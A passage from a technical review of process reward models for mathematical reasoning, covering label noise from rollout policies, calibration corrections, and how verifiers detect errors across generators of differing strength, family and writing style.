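Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems that the rollout policy rarely solved. For the more capable Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could recover from a mistake. Llama's late labels were spread more evenly. Labels were most reliable on problems that the rollout policy usually solved, and the wrong labels there tended to be only a few steps late. These patterns fit the arithmetic above and show that label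 quality varies with the problem as well as the rollout policy.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 rollout policies with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. Each policy's labels agreed with the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps. Guessing would reach 50% if correct and wrong steps were equally common. Using a larger policy did not help much. The general-purpose 32B model reached 63%, and the 1.5B model tuned for mathematics and instructions reached 67%.

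These errors can carry over to the PRM. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution step treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A PRM trained on their uncorrected Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, while one trained on corrected labels gave it 35.8.

Xie and colleagues treat correctness as a property of the step itself, so they count any influence of the rollout policy as noise. That is reasonable for a PRM meant to find mistakes. But if the score is meant to predict success, it should depend on the policy that will finish the solution.

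### Predicted and actual success for six policies

Park and colleagues measured how well the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B predict success for six policies, each finishing its own partial solutions. They used the Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE), a positive Brier score that counts only overestimates, and an average calibration error that gives every bin equal weight. The table shows the ECE before and after their proposed correction. The problems come from MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The two R1 policies are smaller models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1.

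| Policy | MATH500, single attempt | ECE before → after | AIME, single attempt | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 → 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 → 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 → 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 → 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 → 0.069 |
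| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 → 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 → 0.098 |

Park and colleagues conclude that PRMs overestimate success, especially for weaker policies and harder problems. On MATH500, the error falls as the policy gets stronger, with one small exception. On AIME, it tends to rise, with the lowest ECE for the weakest policy and the highest for the strongest. The Brier scores show the same reversal, although the average calibration error is still highest for the weakest policy.

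A rough calculation suggests why. If nearly all the error is overestimation, the PRM's average score is close to the success rate plus the ECE. On MATH500, that is about 0.50 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME, it is about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The PRM evidently gives higher scores to stronger policies' steps, with the average rising by about 40 points from the weakest to the strongest policy on both benchmarks. But actual success rises by 57 points on MATH500 and only 14 on AIME, so weaker policies don't always get worse overestimates.

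Part of the overestimation may come from the training labels rather than the choice of policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on hard labels, which mark a step "correct" if any of eight completions from it succeeds. Without further filtering, a PRM that learned these labels perfectly would give a score of 0.57 to a step from which the rollout policy succeeds 10% of the time. Park and colleagues interpret the score as a probability of success, which the PRM was not trained to predict.

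Their correction retrains only the PRM's output layer. For 500 problems from the MATH training set, they collect partial solutions by a given policy, have that policy finish them many times, and record the success rates. The new output layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

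β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the output becomes a conservative lower estimate.

The median prediction has a lower ECE than the original score for every policy on both datasets, although the average calibration error rose slightly for two policies on MATH500. Simpler methods that rescale all scores in the same way often worked for weak policies on MATH500 but typically failed on AIME. The ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is very low, but a predictor that always returned a number near zero would do about as well.

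The correction has a practical use in deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one right answer with probability C takes about

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. Park and colleagues applied this rule with a maximum of 64 attempts. The original scores were so optimistic that the rule chose about one attempt per MATH500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B got only 22.8% right. With corrected scores, the same policy used 64% of the maximum budget and got 46.2% right, close to the 47.6% it achieved with all 64 attempts.

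### Separating the PRM's error from the policy mismatch

An overestimate can come from a PRM that learned its labels badly or from labels that describe the wrong policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two. Let r be the PRM's score, μ the rollout policy behind the labels and π the policy in use. Then

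r − q_π = (r − q_μ) + (q_μ − q_π)

The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second is the mismatch between the policies. Suppose μ would succeed from a step 90% of the time and π 40% of the time, and the PRM scores the step 0.85. The PRM's error is −0.05 and the mismatch is +0.50, so the score is 0.45 too high for π. More training data from μ could remove the PRM's error but would not change the mismatch. If π were stronger than μ, the mismatch would be negative, and the PRM would tend to underestimate π's chance of success.

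Qiao and colleagues looked for both errors in a PRM for problems with images, built on InternVL3-8B. With the rollout policy unchanged, its errors were spread around zero on new solutions from one of its training sources. They were much larger on geometry problems from a source left out of training. When the weaker InternVL2.5-2B finished the solutions instead, the PRM overestimated success on a familiar source and even more on an unfamiliar one, MathVision.

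The familiar source gives better evidence of a policy mismatch than MathVision, where the problems were new and the weaker model also wrote the partial solutions, so several things changed at once. In this experiment, Qiao and colleagues did not measure both policies' success from the same steps, which would have shown the size of the mismatch directly.

Their method, BayesianPRM, addresses the two errors in turn. It trains several output layers on the same PRM, so each step gets several scores. A small network, trained on held-out data, gives more weight to the scores that are likely to be reliable for that step. The method then favours lower scores by multiplying each weight by exp(−r_m/β₂), where r_m is the score from output layer m and β₂ sets the strength of the adjustment.

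On four image-reasoning benchmarks, BayesianPRM lowered the average ECE from 0.257 for a standard PRM to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. InternVL3-8B both wrote and finished the solutions in these tests, so the results do not show how well the method works across policies. The formula lowers scores without using any information about π, so it would make the same adjustment for a strong policy as for a weak one and could worsen an underestimate. Park and colleagues' correction needs new completions from the policy, but it can adjust to that policy's actual success rate.

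### Monte Carlo, model-judged and human labels

Zheng and colleagues raised the problem of label sources in ProcessBench (December 2024). Three PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and two from the RLHFlow project, had average F1 scores of 26.6 to 31.5. The team's own PRM, trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 56.5. The team suggested that Monte Carlo labels are so closely tied to one model that they fail on steps by other models. They also pointed out that a model can reach the right answer after a mistake, which makes the faulty step look correct.

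They did not test either explanation, and the comparison could not distinguish between them. The three Monte Carlo PRMs were built on Mistral and Llama models, while the PRM trained on human labels was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the training solutions differed too. The PRM trained on human labels was also judging steps written by models other than the one that wrote its training solutions.

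Later work removes the difference in base model. The PRMs in the next table all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B or its instruction-tuned version. The last two columns give results on the flawed and flawless solutions in Omni-MATH, the hardest subset.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Flawless solutions passed, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
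| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo, Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Xie and colleagues | 128,000 | 30.4 | 12.9% | 54.6% |
| The same, after corrections | 128,000 | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |
| Monte Carlo with corrections, *SCAN*, one rollout policy | 101,000 | 56.8 | 41.6% | 52.7% |
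| The same, three rollout policies | 197,000 | 59.1 | 37.8% | 53.1% |
| Monte Carlo and model judge in agreement | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |

The base model does not explain the 2024 gap, because the Qwen model still scores only 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's data. Zhang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by training two PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to judge each step. The PRM trained on the model's judgments scored 6 points higher overall, but the one trained on Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9.

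We would expect that reversal if the rollout policy usually succeeds from correct steps on easy problems but often fails from them on hard ones. A PRM trained on such labels would learn to reject correct steps in solutions to hard problems. Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected almost half of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, while the one trained on judged labels rejected about 5%. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data instead accepted nearly everything.

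*SCAN* provides the strongest evidence that one model's labels can work on other models' steps. Its first PRM was trained on solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with labels based on the same model's completions. That model wrote none of the solutions in ProcessBench, yet the PRM's F1 there matched that of a PRM trained on human labels. Adding data from two more models raised F1 by only 2.3 points.

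The improvement came from selecting training problems that the rollout policy could often solve and from correcting for its ability:

adjusted label = min(soft label / μ's success rate on the whole problem, 1)

Suppose the weak model in the earlier example solves the problem 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. The correct step then scores 0.10 / 0.10 = 1 and the wrong step scores 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, so the correct step ranks higher. *SCAN* applies this adjustment only near the first step from which no completion succeeds, because most labelling mistakes occur near that step.

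Most ProcessBench solutions are by Qwen models, so this result does not show whether the labels carry over to a very different model family. The PRM also rejected 47% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 14% for the PRM trained on human labels, even though their average F1 scores were almost equal. A direct test of Zheng and colleagues' explanation would compare a Monte Carlo PRM's scores on its rollout policy's own solutions with its scores on other models' solutions to the same problems.

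Xie and colleagues also kept a single rollout policy and improved its labels. They first had another model read the successful completions and discount those that had succeeded by correcting the step being labeled. This raised the F1 from 30.4 to a reported 44.3, although the F1 calculated from the detection rates in the same table is about 47. They then retrained the PRM in several rounds, replacing labels that differed sharply from the PRM's own scores, and reached an F1 of 57.4.

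The suggestion that right answers hide faulty steps has better support. Among the 94 flawed MATH solutions in ProcessBench that still reach the right answer, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 9.6% of first errors, about half its rate on all flawed MATH solutions. The PRM trained on human labels located 50.0%, slightly above its overall rate. The 2024 contrast therefore seems to come more from faulty labels than from a special difficulty with other models' steps. The rollout policy is still a main cause of the faulty labels, because its ability determines which steps are mislabeled.

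Zhang and colleagues got their best results by keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. Only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, so at least one source must have been wrong about most of the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on a larger filtered dataset, scored 73.5 and was still the best PRM in Xie and colleagues' January 2026 comparison. The 72B version scored 78.3. The filtered labels depend on both the rollout policy and the judge, and both can give the same wrong label.

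The order of the label sources changes when the test is best-of-8 selection. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy, Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo PRM averaged 65.9%, the one with judged labels 65.3% and the one with human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, but best-of-8 checks only the final answer, which is also the basis of Monte Carlo labels. The best way to combine step scores also depended on the label source. For PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, the score of the last step selected better solutions than the product or the minimum, because it estimates the success of the whole solution. For PRMs with human or judged labels, the product and the minimum worked better.

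## How detection changes with the strength and family of the generator

Faulty labels are one reason verifiers miss errors, but some generators also make errors that are harder to find, even for a PRM trained on perfect labels. Detection could depend on how strong the generator is and whether it comes from the same model family as the verifier. Most of the evidence concerns prompted verifiers, and much of it concerns verdicts on whole solutions, so applying it to trained PRMs takes some inference.

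### Detection across fifteen generators

Zhou and colleagues made the fullest comparison, using each of 15 models as both a generator and a verifier. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems were 2,347 maths questions from eight benchmarks, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 questions on reasoning in natural language. Each generator attempted every problem 64 times. Each verifier read a problem and a solution without seeing the reference answer, wrote out its reasoning and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

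Strong and weak generators fail on different problems, which would distort a raw comparison of error detection rates (TNR). Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated TNR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and TPR only on problems that every generator got right at least once. They drew one solution per problem from each generator and averaged the results over eight draws.

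On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B (TNR 0.68) and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, the stronger generator (TNR 0.17). TPR was above 0.7 for most verifier-generator pairs and rose towards 1 as generators got stronger. The pattern was similar in all three domains and for nearly all verifiers.

A "pass" from this verifier is therefore much weaker evidence that a solution is correct when Qwen3-32B wrote it. Even with a perfect TPR, a pass would multiply the odds that the solution is correct by only 1 / 0.83 = 1.2, compared with 1 / 0.32 = 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

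The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 could include a family effect, because Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, while Llama-3.1-8B comes from Meta. But nine of the 15 verifiers are not Qwen models, and the trend holds for nearly all 15, so family cannot be the whole explanation.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier and two Qwen3 verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict. They also tried two other prompts, one of which required the verifier to solve the problem first. In every case, TNR fell as generators got stronger, though apparently by less for the two reasoning verifiers.

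Verifiers accepted more correct solutions as problems got easier, but their TNR showed no consistent trend. TPR was lower on hard problems partly because verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the generator's. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had arrived at 1/5. A second model checked GPT-4o's wrong rejections on hard problems and found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of them.

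This finding is relevant to ProcessBench, where PRMs locate fewer first errors as the problems get harder and the weakest generators drop out. If difficulty also had little effect on how well PRMs detect errors, the change of generators would have to explain more of that decline. However, the finding may not carry over, because locating an error is harder than rejecting a solution. It also doesn't hold for every kind of verifier, since the two reasoning verifiers detected more errors on easier problems.

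### What filtering gains from each generator

When a verifier detects few of a strong generator's errors, filtering out the solutions it rejects improves accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 64 solutions to each of 181 moderately easy maths problems and measured the share of accepted solutions that were correct. Filtering reduced Gemma2-27B's lead in accuracy over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Accuracy rose most for generators of low to middling strength, because GPT-4o detected many of their errors and still accepted most of their correct solutions.

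On the same problems, filtering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy only from 93.8% to 95.4%. A generator that starts at 93.8% has little room to improve, but GPT-4o's verdicts also carried little information. Filtering by them raised the odds of a correct solution from about 15 to about 21, a factor of only 1.4. This factor is rough because both percentages are averages over problems.

GPT-4o was a stronger verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as generators got stronger, because both missed more errors. In natural-language reasoning, both detected fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B detected slightly more than GPT-4o did.

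Park and colleagues' results for a trained PRM look similar, because best-of-64 selection helped their weakest policy much more than their strongest. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a PRM could accept most of a strong policy's errors at a fixed threshold and still rank that policy's correct solutions above its incorrect ones.

### Surface errors and consistent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in detection to the kinds of errors that strong generators make. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the probability that two people, each choosing one of the first six primes at random, choose numbers with an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one person chooses 2, but then counted that case among the even sums and gave a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. A verifier can catch this kind of error without solving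 the problem, because the solution contradicts itself.

In their account, strong generators more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it with correct arithmetic. To reject such a solution, a verifier has to detect the missing case or solve the problem independently.

To test this on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong solutions from a pool of 98,782 for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. Stronger generators had surface errors in a smaller share of their wrong solutions.

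The result fits their explanation but has two weaknesses. GPT-4.1-mini may miss more errors in a strong generator's solutions, as the verifiers did. The analysis also links surface errors to generators but doesn't show that these errors determine the verifiers' verdicts. A more direct test would compare, for each generator, how often verifiers reject wrong solutions with surface errors and wrong solutions without them. If the explanation is right, rejection rates should differ much less between generators when the type of error is the same, as in the invented example of the weak and strong generators.

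The explanation may also apply to PRMs. A PRM takes the earlier steps as input when it scores a new one, so it can in principle detect contradictions and arithmetic slips. A missing case is harder to detect because every step in the solution may be true. Song and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did worse on omitted conditions than on contradicted facts, which is consistent with this explanation.

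### How much grading noise could explain

Another possible explanation is that some of the "wrong" solutions are actually right. Automatic graders sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format, and some reference answers are themselves wrong. Let p be the share of a generator's answers that are correct and ε the share of those that the grader marks wrong. If the grader never marks a wrong answer as correct, the misgraded share of the "wrong" pool is

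w = pε / (pε + 1 − p)

With ε = 1%, w is about 16% for a generator that is right 95% of the time, but only 0.7% for one that is right 40% of the time. The same grader therefore contaminates the strong generator's pool more than 20 times as much. A good verifier accepts the misgraded solutions, and each acceptance counts against it:

measured TNR = (1 − w) × true TNR + w × (1 − TPR)

Suppose the verifier has a true TNR of 0.68 and a TPR of 0.95 for both generators. Its measured TNR would stay at 0.68 for the weak generator and fall to 0.58 for the strong one.

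The effect can be larger when the evaluator draws one "wrong" solution per problem, as in Zhou and colleagues' design. In an invented example, a strong generator always solves 80 easy problems out of 100 and solves the other 20 three quarters of the time, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If 1% of solutions are misgraded at random, the chance that at least one of 64 correct attempts at an easy problem is marked wrong is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%. About 38 of the 80 easy problems would then enter the pool, each with the same weight as a problem the generator really does get wrong. The table compares several versions of this example.

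| Grading errors and sampling | Misgraded share of the pool | Measured TNR |
|---|---|---|
| No grading errors | 0% | 0.68 |
| One easy problem has a wrong reference answer | 5% | 0.65 |
| Random errors, all "wrong" attempts pooled | 16% | 0.58 |
| Random errors, one attempt per problem, two equally strong generators must also have a "wrong" attempt | 32% | 0.48 |
| Random errors, one attempt per problem | 66% | 0.26 |

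The fourth row is closest to the actual design, which kept only problems that all 15 generators got wrong at least once. This requirement removes many easy problems that a single grading error would otherwise let into the pool. Misgrading would lower a true TNR of 0.68 to 0.17 only if it affected about 81% of the pool, a larger share than in any of these cases.

A random misgrading rate of 1% is probably also too high. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers that their main grading program marked wrong, using other answer-matching programs and two language models that compared each answer with the reference. These checks would catch many formatting problems, but not wrong reference answers. TNR also fell on the multiple-choice questions, where answers come in fewer formats.

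Grading noise may therefore exaggerate the fall in TNR, but it probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Noise could also contribute to the trend in surface errors, because a correct solution misgraded as wrong usually has no surface errors. The simplest check would be for a mathematician to re-mark a sample of the Qwen3-32B solutions that were graded as wrong but accepted by the verifiers.

### Human labels on frontier models' proofs

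Hard2Verify avoids the problem of answer matching because human experts marked every step. Pandit and colleagues gave 80 problems from ten recent olympiads to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions totaling 1,860 steps. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution, which then went through three rounds of review.

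The annotators had official solutions for reference but could accept other valid approaches. They marked a step wrong if it applied a theorem whose conditions did not hold or made an inference without enough support. If a proof missed a case, they marked its conclusion wrong. They marked 42% of all steps wrong.

The table shows results for six trained PRMs and, for comparison, two prompted verifiers.

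| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 28.0% | 25.6% |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 24.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 93.5% | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6% | 25.5% | 5.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 74.5% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 94.4% | 78.7% | 62.7% |
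| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 96.8% | 15.3% | 10.1% |

The labelling convention makes the PRMs look worse in the middle column, because a PRM that scores each later step separately will pass many that the annotators rejected for building on a mistake. The last column avoids this problem, but the PRMs still do badly there. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 55.2% of first errors on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench and only 25.6% here, although harder problems and stricter marking probably explain part of the difference.

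The PRM results also rest on fewer solutions than the benchmark contains. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the 200 solutions to choose each PRM's threshold. The published percentages for the two Qwen PRMs fit a test set of 18 flawless and 82 flawed solutions, which suggests that the PRMs were scored on the other 100. If so, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the first error in 23 of 82 flawed solutions (28%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points) and accepted only 10 of 18 flawless ones. The PRMs also had the advantage of thresholds fitted to solutions from the same three generators they were tested on, which a developer with a new policy and no labels would not have.

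### Detection by author on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues report how well three prompted verifiers detect wrong steps, broken down by the model that wrote the solution. The verifiers are the same three models that wrote the solutions. All three detected Claude Sonnet 4's wrong steps most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest generator, so this result, based on human labels, agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding.

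However, strength does not predict the rest of the order. A generator that makes fewer errors does not necessarily make errors that are harder to find. GPT-5 wrote more flawless solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models had their lowest TNR when checking Gemini's solutions.

The labelling convention may also make Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes look easier to detect than they were. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and had the lowest share of steps correct. One early mistake can make many later steps count as wrong, and a verifier that detects the mistake can then reject all of them. Detection rates for the first error in each generator's solutions would give a better comparison.

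Some of the errors that verifiers missed on this benchmark resemble the ones Zhou and colleagues describe in their explanation. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials after proving it for a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left a case out of a proof by cases. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, prompted as a verifier, accepted both steps. Weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, accepted 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones.

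Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic that a verifier can be weaker than the generator. When each of the three models checked its own solutions, it usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, the share written correctly is easy to exceed, because a verifier that simply accepted every step would already match it.

### Verifiers judging their own errors

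Gemini 2.5 Pro had a low TNR on its own solutions, which Pandit and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models have difficulty correcting their own errors. Gemini may be especially lenient towards its own errors, or those errors may be hard for any verifier to detect, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know whether Gemini does worse on its own errors than its general leniency and the difficulty of those errors would predict.

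Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made this comparison for medical questions about images. They prompted six open models that handle both images and text to judge whole answers, so the experiment involved no trained PRMs and no step labels. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told who had written them. Their statistical model separates three influences, roughly as follows:

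log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = verifier's general leniency + how acceptable the generator's errors are + own-error effect, if the verifier and generator are the same model

All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher than for comparable errors by other models. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of such errors by other models would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

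Grading errors probably explain little of this result. An expert agreed with the automatic grader on 98 of 100 answers, and the models got only about 41% of the questions right. Even if the grader marked 2% of correct answers wrong, those answers would make up only about 1.4% of all the answers marked wrong.

A more likely cause is that the models repeat their mistakes. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A verifier that only solved the problem again and compared answers would therefore detect about 21% of its own errors. Jin and colleagues got better results from a procedure that identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then checks the image for that detail. It accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best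 existing method they tested.

The effect may be a different size in mathematics. Some of the medical questions are yes-or-no questions, which have only one possible wrong answer, so a model that gets one wrong twice must give the same wrong answer both times. An olympiad proof can go wrong in many ways, so two failed attempts may contain different errors.

Another kind of self-leniency depends on whether the verifier sees the error in its own output or as external text. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a result by Tsui (2025) that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they appeared as external text. A PRM always receives solutions as external text, so this effect should not apply to it. The effect Jin and colleagues found is more relevant to PRMs because it appeared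 in a fresh context with authorship hidden.

### Verifiers from the same family

If a model repeats its own mistakes, related models might share some of them, so a verifier might miss errors that a generator from the same family tends to make. Consistent with this, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou and colleagues mention as concurrent work, found that verification across families is particularly effective.

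Comparisons between families also have to account for generator strength. Qwen3-32B is one of the strongest generators in Zhou and colleagues' set, and most verifiers have trouble detecting its errors. A Qwen verifier could therefore have a low TNR on Qwen solutions even if sharing a family with the generator doesn't make errors harder for it to detect.

Jin and colleagues' own-error effect compares a model's own errors with those of all the other models, so it does not isolate the effect of family. Two of their six models, Gemma-4 and MedGemma-1.5, belong to Google's Gemma family. If these two tend to miss the same kinds of errors, each will accept more of the other's errors. That would raise the baseline and make the own-error effect look smaller for both models.

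### Whether PRMs share their base model's blind spots

A PRM starts with its base model's gaps in knowledge, and a policy from the same family may have the same gaps. Training could fill the PRM's gaps, but only if the labels mark the relevant errors.

Monte Carlo labels have an advantage here, because they can mark a step wrong even if every model in the family would accept it, as long as the rollout policy doesn't recover from the mistake. Labels from a model judge are more likely to reproduce blind spots, since any error the judge misses is labeled correct.

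For their best PRMs, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and the Qwen judge agreed. This filter could leave a PRM with few training examples of the errors that its own model family is worst at detecting. If a Qwen generator often makes a mistake that the Qwen judge accepts but the Monte Carlo labels mark wrong, the filter removes the solutions containing it. We infer this risk from the procedure, and its size depends on how many of the discarded solutions contain such errors.

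Han's theoretical analysis shows why shared blind spots would matter even to a developer who uses several verifiers. Suppose a share b of the generator's errors always gets past every verifier in a family, and a share p of its solutions is correct. If the verifiers never reject correct solutions, the precision after any number of checks is at most

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If half of the solutions are correct and 20% of the errors get past every verifier in a family, precision cannot exceed 83%, however many verifiers from that family the developer adds. A verifier from another family could raise the limit if it missed different errors. For example, if only 5% of the errors got past both families, the limit would be 95%. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, and real verifiers also reject some correct solutions.

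Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its lowest reasoning setting and took a majority vote over up to 16 verdicts per step. Voting brought no meaningful improvement, but letting the same model reason for longer in a single run raised the harmonic mean of its step-level TPR and TNR from 59.7 to 70.9. Repeated runs of one verifier evidently make many of the same mistakes. Averaging several PRMs built on the same base model might have the same limitation.

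A direct test for trained PRMs would cross two base models with two policies. The detection rates in this table are invented.

| | Errors by a Qwen policy | Errors by a Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| PRM built on Qwen | 50% | 70% |
| PRM built on Llama | 55% | 65% |

The Qwen-based PRM does 20 points worse on the Qwen policy's errors, but the Llama-based PRM also does 10 points worse on them. Half of the gap therefore appears even with an unrelated PRM. The other 10 points come from the match between PRM and policy, which is what shared blind spots would produce:

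(50 − 70) − (55 − 65) = −10

The two PRMs would need to be trained on the same solutions and labels, and the two policies should attempt the same problems. With detection rates near 50%, about 380 flawed solutions from each policy would give this difference a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fewer solutions would be enough if the two PRMs tended to miss the same errors.

Published ProcessBench scores cannot replace this test, because they pool solutions from all the generators and the PRMs differ in training data as well as base model. Qwen models wrote most of the ProcessBench solutions, so if PRMs do tend to miss the errors that models in their base family make, the benchmark would be unusually hard for PRMs built on Qwen. Those PRMs would then catch more of the errors made by an equally strong generator from another family than their ProcessBench scores suggest.

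## How writing style and format shift step scores

A PRM can score two generators' solutions differently even if the solutions contain the same errors, because the generators write differently. Most comparisons between generators mix this effect with differences in the errors, such as the surface errors of weak models. Measuring it separately requires solutions that differ in wording or layout but contain the same mathematics.

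For example, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 consists of 50 pairs that each equal −1, so the answer is −50. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) prints seven models' solutions to this problem. The steps in the table are invented but imitate the styles of those solutions.

| Style | The same step |
|---|---|
| Terse | 50 pairs of −1, total −50. |
| Textbook | Group the terms as (1 − 2) + (3 − 4) + … + (99 − 100). Each of the 50 pairs equals −1, so the sum is 50 × (−1) = −50. |
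| Exploratory | Maybe pairs would work? 1 − 2 is −1, and so is 3 − 4. That makes 50 pairs, so −50. Hold on, try it with four terms: 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 = −2, which is two pairs. Fine, −50. |

All three steps are correct, so a PRM that measures correctness should score them equally. The scores from a PRM that predicts success could reasonably differ, since a policy that checks its work may be more likely to recover from a later mistake.

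Solutions that differ in style often differ in method too. DeepSeekMath-7B solved this problem by adding the odd and even numbers separately and subtracting 2,550 from 2,500. If a PRM scored that solution lower than one that paired the numbers, the cause could be the unusual method, the wording or both.

### Guiding seven policies with one PRM

Dontsov and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to guide seven policies on MATH500, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, a set of quantitative reasoning problems. Four policies were standard mathematics models, and three were reasoning models, which write a long exploratory trace before they answer. At each step, the policy wrote five possible continuations, each ending at the next blank line, and the procedure kept the one with the highest PRM score. The table shows accuracy without and with guidance.

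| Policy | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | standard | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | standard | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | standard | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | standard | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | reasoning | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
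| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | reasoning | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |

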